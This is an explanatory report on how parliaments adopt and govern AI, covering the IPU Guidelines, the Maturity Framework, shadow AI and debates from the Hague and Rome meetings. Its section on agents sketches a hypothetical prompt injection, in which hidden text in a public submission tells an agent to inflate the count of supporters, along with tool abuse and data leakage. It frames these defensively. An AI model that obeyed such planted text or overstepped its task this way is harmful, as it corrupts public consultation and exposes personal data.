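*The role of AI in parliaments*, a chapter of the IPU's Guidelines, describes the use cases as a help to parliaments in developing their own proposals, and acknowledges that many possible uses remain unexplored or at the pilot stage. The IPU never presented the collection as a survey, and even an untested idea can be a good starting point, so complaints about the count have a fair answer. But a parliament choosing between two ideas would want to know which one had already worked somewhere. A field for the system's status would have provided this information,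 and the booklet of case studies planned in 2026 may partly fill the gap.

### Choosing among too many ideas

Some parliaments now have more use cases than they can build. The Bundestag has identified about 180 with its AI Cloverleaf Model. The IPU's *Prioritizing AI use cases at the German Bundestag* (2025) describes the model's three overlapping areas: legislative work, support services such as research and translation, and internal administration. Departments break their work down into tasks, much as in the STEP method's segmentation stage, and note on a shared digital whiteboard where AI could help. Managers can then see which needs overlap and invest in one tool for several departments. This is a good way to find shared needs, but the IPU's account does not explain how the Bundestag ranks projects that are equally widely shared.

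In *From AI Use Cases to AI Transformation*, Albin (2026), the Bundestag's deputy secretary general, told parliamentary officials in Istanbul that they "certainly shouldn't equate use cases with AI applications". Albin gave three examples of AI in productive use: a transcription tool, synthetic voices for podcasts and tutorials, and live subtitles that a person monitors. As of 2025, about 250 people had used the transcription tool to transcribe 2,344 hours of meetings. Other projects, including a search tool for the research service's reports, were still pilots. Albin also said that individuals felt their workload had fallen, but that this was still hard to measure objectively.

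About 70 Bundestag employees from 26 divisions tried chatbots for four months in 2025 and recorded 136 use cases, which the organizers sorted into ten categories. The trial used a scaled-down open-source chatbot on the Bundestag's own server. After learning what staff wanted from a chatbot, the Bundestag began evaluating more powerful models from outside suppliers.

Canada's House of Commons treats AI requests as part of its ordinary IT planning, according to the IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2025). It collects ideas from consultations and workshops, and from watching which AI tools people already bring to work. This "shadow AI" is a risk, but it also shows which tools people want. *The AI journey of the House of Commons of Canada* (Lindia, 2025) explains that the House tracks this use through anonymous network traffic reports, which could lead it to offer approved versions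 of popular tools.

Staff then sort the requests and talk to the people who made them. Many turn out to be the same request in different words. Victoria Lindia, who works on the House's AI strategy, said at the webinar that people often need "a research tool or a forecasting tool". The House scores each use case on complexity, priority, timeline, value to the organization and number of users. If an existing tool meets the need, the House deploys it quickly. Otherwise, the request joins a queue ordered by score. The IPU's summary does not give the weights, which matter because a heavy weight on the number of users would favour general office tools over a specialized one for a few legal drafters.

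*AI for Parliamentary Transcriptions* (Frappier and Evraire, 2026) lists the House's criteria for choosing transcription software: accuracy, support for both official languages without relying on the interpreters' audio, and the ability to process a segment again after an error. The software must also run on the House's own premises, partly to protect recordings of closed meetings. Brazil's Chamber uses a cloud service for transcription.

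## From guidance to practice, 2025–2026

After the Guidelines were published, the Hub's members began the harder job of putting such advice into practice. They met in The Hague in June 2025 and in Rome in May 2026, and the CIP ran webinars between the two meetings. In The Hague, they agreed that parliaments could manage AI through established forms of governance. In Rome, they were less confident, because MPs and parliamentary staff were adopting AI faster than their institutions could write rules for it.

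### Golden rules in The Hague

Many parliamentary staff already use AI, so a parliament that waits for a complete AI policy leaves them without rules in the meantime. According to the IPU's *The road to AI maturity* (2025), the most practical idea in The Hague was to start with a few "golden rules" in plain language. One such rule might be never to paste an unpublished draft into a public chatbot. Canada's House of Commons took a similar approach, which it called a "toddler strategy". It left AI tools accessible, warned people about the risks and taught them safer habits. The IPU judged this more effective than restrictive policies but published no figures to support the comparison.

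The participants also accepted that every AI system has some bias, and that a parliament should therefore decide how much it can tolerate and manage the rest. This is sensible where staff can measure the bias. If transcription software makes more mistakes with women's voices, as Brazil's Chamber found, editors can spend more time on women's speeches. Setting a tolerable level is much harder for a tool that summarizes political arguments, and the participants do not seem to have proposed a method.

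Their third piece of advice was to sort out data before investing heavily in AI, since poor data did more damage than anything else. Parliaments buying AI often discovered what they needed only when a pilot was 90 per cent complete, too late for a contract that fixed every requirement at the start. The Spanish Senate dealt with this by using framework contracts, which settle general terms with a supplier and leave the details of each job for later.

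### From five levels to six

Participants at the meeting in The Hague discussed a draft scale of AI maturity with five levels: foundation, experimentation, strategic implementation, integration and innovation leadership. Andy Williamson of the CIP, one of the three editors of the Guidelines, then wrote the final text, *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments* (Williamson, 2025), with support from Andy Richardson and Avinash Bikha. The IPU released it at a conference in Malaysia in November 2025, as BGIPU reported. In it, Williamson thanks the Hub, and in particular Bahrain's Shura Council, the Brazilian Chamber, Canada's House of Commons, the UK Parliament and Zambia's National Assembly.

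The final version has six levels, because it adds a Level 0 for parliaments where a few people use AI informally and no policy exists. A parliament judges itself separately in four areas:

| Level | Governance | Technical capability | Organizational capability | Democratic impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Ad hoc | No policies | Informal use without support | Not considered | Not considered |
| 1. Initial | Basic structure and first policies | Review of infrastructure, basic data governance | General awareness, basic training | Basic democratic values considered |
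| 2. Emerging | Ethical framework, systematic risk management | Pilots, security protocols | Training for specific roles, network of champions | Controlled improvements to administration |
| 3. Implementation | Enforcement, transparent reporting | Wider deployment, custom systems | Skills across departments | Better public engagement, support for lawmaking |
| 4. Integration | Adaptive rules, real-time monitoring | Advanced integration, prediction | Embedded expertise | Better decisions, a more effective institution |
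| 5. Leadership | Global standard-setting | Emerging and autonomous systems | Own research | Democratic innovation, global influence |

A parliament may advance faster in some areas than in others. Williamson gives the example of a parliament with Level 4 technology but Level 2 governance, which is a worrying combination. The Framework provides sample questions and metrics for each parliament to adapt, but no points or pass marks. One parliament's Level 2 may therefore be another's Level 3, so the Framework is better for tracking a single parliament over time than for comparing several.

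The upper levels are questionable because Level 5 includes autonomous systems, which a parliament might have good reasons never to adopt. One of the sample metrics is the number of AI applications in operation, which would rise even if nobody found them useful. Martin Chungong, the IPU's secretary general, partly answers this in the foreword by saying that not every parliament needs to reach the highest levels.

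### How two senates used the Framework

Manuel Pereira, the Spanish Senate's IT director, described one early use of the Framework at a webinar on 4 February 2026. The Senate had used automated transcription since 2020, had its own AI guidelines and ran AI on its own hardware for security. When staff applied the Framework, they found that the Senate's technical capability was fairly strong but its governance and democratic impact lagged. They also found that the guidelines lacked measurable performance indicators and processes for managing risk, according to the IPU's *Introducing the AI Maturity Framework* (2026).

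By then the Spanish Senate was working on usage indicators, channels for reporting incidents and a public inventory of its AI systems. These would fill some of the gaps, although it isn't clear whether the assessment prompted them. Pereira also found the Framework helpful for persuading senior managers that AI was more than an IT project.

Marike van Santen of the Dutch Senate was more positive, saying that her team had achieved more than it realized. The team was using the Framework to structure a two-year plan and to gauge the maturity of the other chamber, with which it hoped to work. A small senate can't expect to reach Level 5 in everything, but it could manage individual Level 5 activities, such as contributing to research.

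Both accounts come from people who carried out the assessments, within about three months of the Framework's publication. They are good evidence that the Framework helps staff organize their thinking. It was too early for either senate to show that the Framework had made their AI systems safer or more useful.

More than 180 people took part in the webinar, and those who answered a poll placed their parliaments at Levels 0, 1 and 2 in roughly equal numbers. The IPU put even the most advanced parliaments between Levels 2 and 3. The poll recorded individual impressions, and several people may have answered for the same parliament, but the result suggests that Level 0 was a necessary addition.

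### Shadow AI and approved tools

Participants in Rome reported that much AI use in parliaments was informal and undeclared. They advised against a ban, as the Guidelines had. The IPU recommends that parliaments compete with this "shadow AI" by supplying approved tools, along with guidelines, training and support. One parliament, which the IPU does not name, built a library of approved software interfaces that staff can connect their own tools to, so that their work at least passes through systems the parliament has tested.

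This has a good security argument behind it, because companies may train their models on what people type into free public tools, whereas a parliament can negotiate the terms of a licensed one. Some parliaments had begun supplying tools before the Rome meeting. At an October 2025 webinar, the UK Parliament described a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 267 participants. Brazil's Chamber said it had given all its users an assistant, Ulysses Chat, that draws on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

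But an approved office assistant with access to a parliament's files can put unpublished committee material into a document without anyone asking it to, and so break the parliament's rules. Personal chatbots mostly don't carry this risk because they generally have only the text that someone pastes into them. Participants suggested labelling sensitive documents so that the assistant ignores them. That works only if staff label consistently, and parliaments have the least control over emails and working drafts, which these assistants use most. A parliament with disorderly files might do better to start with a chatbot that can't access them.

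Some members buy AI tools with their parliamentary allowances, outside any institutional contract, and several parliaments said they later had to take responsibility for these unplanned purchases. Officials can instruct staff but usually have much less say over what elected members buy, so offering members a better alternative may be the only practical option.

### Too few people, and suppliers who can leave

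The Rome participants named capacity as the main barrier to using AI, ahead of funding. The two overlap because money pays for staff, but a parliament with a budget may still fail to recruit specialists or lack permission to create posts. Most parliaments had added AI to the duties of existing staff.

The IPU recommends assigning five functions by name: decision maker, coordinator, product owner, enabler and user. None has to be a new job. For a transcription tool, the secretary general might decide whether to adopt it, the IT manager might coordinate it with other projects, and the head of the records office might own it and answer for its quality. Someone else would arrange training for the editors who use it. The advice is clear and inexpensive to follow, but the IT manager would still have to fit the coordination into existing working hours.

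AI could also make the shortage worse in the long run. Junior staff learn procedure partly by doing the routine work that parliaments are most likely to automate. An official who has never summarized a debate by hand may be a poor judge of a machine's summary. Participants raised this concern but did not agree on a remedy.

Dependence on a supplier had already caused problems for one parliament. Two weeks before the meeting, a provider had switched off the model it was using, and staff had to find, test and validate a replacement at short notice. The IPU advises parliaments to identify which suppliers and countries they rely on, plan for disruption and make sure they can move their work elsewhere. It considers complete independence unrealistic for most parliaments and favours a mixture, with commercial models for ordinary work and stricter requirements for sensitive data.

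South Africa's parliament already divides its systems along these lines, keeping internal data on its own premises and external data in the cloud. Running a model in-house, as the Spanish Senate does, prevents a supplier from withdrawing it overnight, but the parliament then has to buy the hardware and find people to maintain it, which worsens any existing staff shortage.

### Agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps without waiting for a person to approve each one. Some parliaments were already trying agents, and the Rome participants doubted that ordinary AI governance could deal with them. They identified three risks, which a hypothetical example makes easier to see. South Africa's parliament wants AI to help process public submissions, which often number in the hundreds of thousands. Suppose an agent sorted them, emailed people for missing details and drafted a report:

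- **Prompt injection** means that someone hides instructions in material the agent reads. A submission could contain invisible text telling the agent to count it as 5,000 supporters.
- **Tool abuse** means that the agent uses its abilities beyond their intended purpose. It might email the draft report to everyone who made a submission.
- **Data leakage** means that the agent exposes information it came across during the task, such as a witness's home address.

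The meeting proposed human control at critical decision points, oversight that does not depend on the agent, and isolation of the agent from other systems. In the example, an official would approve every outgoing email and the final report, separate software would check the number of submissions, and the agent would have no access to the rest of the parliament's email. The IPU stresses that before an agent starts work, a parliament must decide who will supervise it, how and at which steps, rather than merely promise human oversight in a policy. Parliaments should also redesign a poor process before giving it to an agent, because the agent would probably amplify its faults.

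In *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (2026), Beatriz Rey, a political scientist at the University of Lisbon, compares two approaches to deciding which decisions count as critical. She reports that Mark Egge, a self-described "AI evangelist", argued for flexibility, telling a meeting of American state legislatures that the amount of human review should depend on the stakes. Chile's Chamber of Deputies is stricter. Every institutional document must carry a colour-coded declaration of AI involvement, and nobody may cite a fully automated document as an official source, even if it is accurate.

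Rey prefers a framework called "Institutional AI", which permanently reserves voting, signing and authenticating the official record for people and lets AI do more of the drafting. The POPVOX Foundation, which publishes Rey's newsletter, developed the framework, so the recommendation is not neutral. Still, a fixed list has an advantage over a sliding scale because officials can't gradually shorten it whenever they are busy.

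### Evidence of uptake

The IPU told the Rome meeting that 88 per cent of parliaments reported using AI. This was a preliminary figure from its *World e-Parliament Report 2026*, a survey of digital technology in parliaments published in November. The figure does not show how many had a policy or trained their staff, and the IPU's accounts of the meeting do not define use.

The final survey covered 118 chambers in 89 countries, or about 44 per cent of the world's chambers. If the preliminary share of 88 per cent held for all 118, about 104 chambers reported using AI. The number worldwide is surely higher, but 88 per cent could overstate the worldwide share because chambers with little digital work to report may have been less likely to answer.

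High use of AI would not show that the Guidelines had worked either, because staff would have taken up chatbots anyway and the Guidelines were meant to make parliaments use AI more carefully. Better evidence would be a parliament that changed its rules or dropped a risky project because of them.

The most obvious examples of parliaments following the Guidelines are unconvincing. The Italian Chamber of Deputies adopted a similar framework, with mandatory risk assessments, human responsibility and training, in April 2024, eight months before the Guidelines came out and in the same month that the Hub began outlining them. If either influenced the other at that stage, it is more likely that Italy influenced the Hub. The UK Parliament issued its guidance for members in December 2024, the same month as the Guidelines. Sarah Davies, Clerk Assistant of the House of Commons, had already offered secretaries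 general a six-point plan in 2023. She returned to that plan in Istanbul in *Experimentation with and governance of use of AI within the UK Parliament* (Davies, 2026), including the question of whether AI was only a "digital" discussion.

The Spanish Senate provides some evidence to the contrary. Its staff contributed to the Guidelines, which include detailed questionnaires on risk, yet its own rules still lacked risk management processes when it applied the Maturity Framework. The Senate may have written those rules before the Guidelines, but the case suggests that an institution can help write good advice without following it. The evidence of influence is also stronger for the Framework than for the Guidelines, because Spanish staff can name what they learned from the Framework.

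The Rome meeting was held in part to agree on further outputs, including updated guidelines and new case studies. In its summary, the IPU set no date for either and still directed readers to the December 2024 edition of the guidelines. Its list of future work covers training, specialist roles, dependence on suppliers and the governance of agents. Case studies would be especially valuable if parliaments included the failures they came to Rome to discuss, with names and costs.

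### Governance first, or everything at once?

The IPU and the European Parliament held the World e-Parliament Conference in Brussels on 17 and 18 November 2026. The IPU's *World e-Parliament Conference 2026* (2026) programme also offered a separate event the day before for chief information officers and other senior technical staff, the kind of staff who attend the Hub's meetings. The new survey report prompted an argument there about the order in which parliaments should modernize.

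The IPU recommends governance first, then data, then technology. Unathi Thosago, chief information officer of the South African Parliament, argued for working on all three at once, in short cycles, so that a parliament does not fall behind in any of them. The case for the IPU's order is that rules are harder to impose once people depend on a tool. An argument for Thosago's approach is that staff already use AI, so a parliament that postpones technology until its rules are complete will mostly get more shadow AI.

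In *Governance, Data, Technology*, Rey (2026) asks what each step involves. "Governance" in the IPU's report can mean a digital strategy, rules for AI or the management of data. "Data" covers both published bills and confidential drafts, and "technology" ranges from cloud services, which 83 per cent of parliaments use, to AI. It is also unclear whether the order applies to all new technology or mainly to AI. A strict reading would rule out using AI to digitize old records or label bills consistently, although this could be the quickest way to get the data ready. Rey finds Thosago's approach more sensible here.

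Rey also objects that the IPU gives most of the practical responsibility for AI to staff. IT teams can choose a cloud service, but members should help decide on a tool that drafts bills or answers voters. The IPU itself says accountability "remains largely unaddressed" in how parliaments govern AI.

Experience so far does not settle the dispute. Mauritius set up its governance before building an AI portal on its own parliamentary records, as the IPU recommends. The Spanish Senate also calls its approach sequenced, but its transcription system and its staff's informal use of AI both predate its rules. The Hub's advice in Rome points to a compromise in which a parliament starts with one purpose and a limited set of data, gets the controls right, and then moves on to the next. This puts governance first in each project without requiring a parliament to complete all its governance before trying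 AI.

This would suit small parliaments best, because the full sequence is hard for them to carry out. It begins with a multi-year digital plan, a group of members and senior staff to oversee it, and checks before each new system. The least digitally advanced parliaments have almost no AI governance, according to the IPU, and few people to create it. Much of the advice comes from institutions such as the Brazilian Chamber, which could add AI to the duties of existing boards and IT governance units, an option that parliaments without such units don't have.

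Sharing systems could help parliaments more than further guidance. In Rome, the participants suggested that parliaments reuse one another's systems and explore common infrastructure for AI agents. Regional hubs may be better placed to organize this among small neighbouring parliaments with similar needs. The IPU (2026) reported that the Southern African hub chose more basic priorities for 2026, including webinars on voice-to-text software, cybersecurity and digital accessibility.
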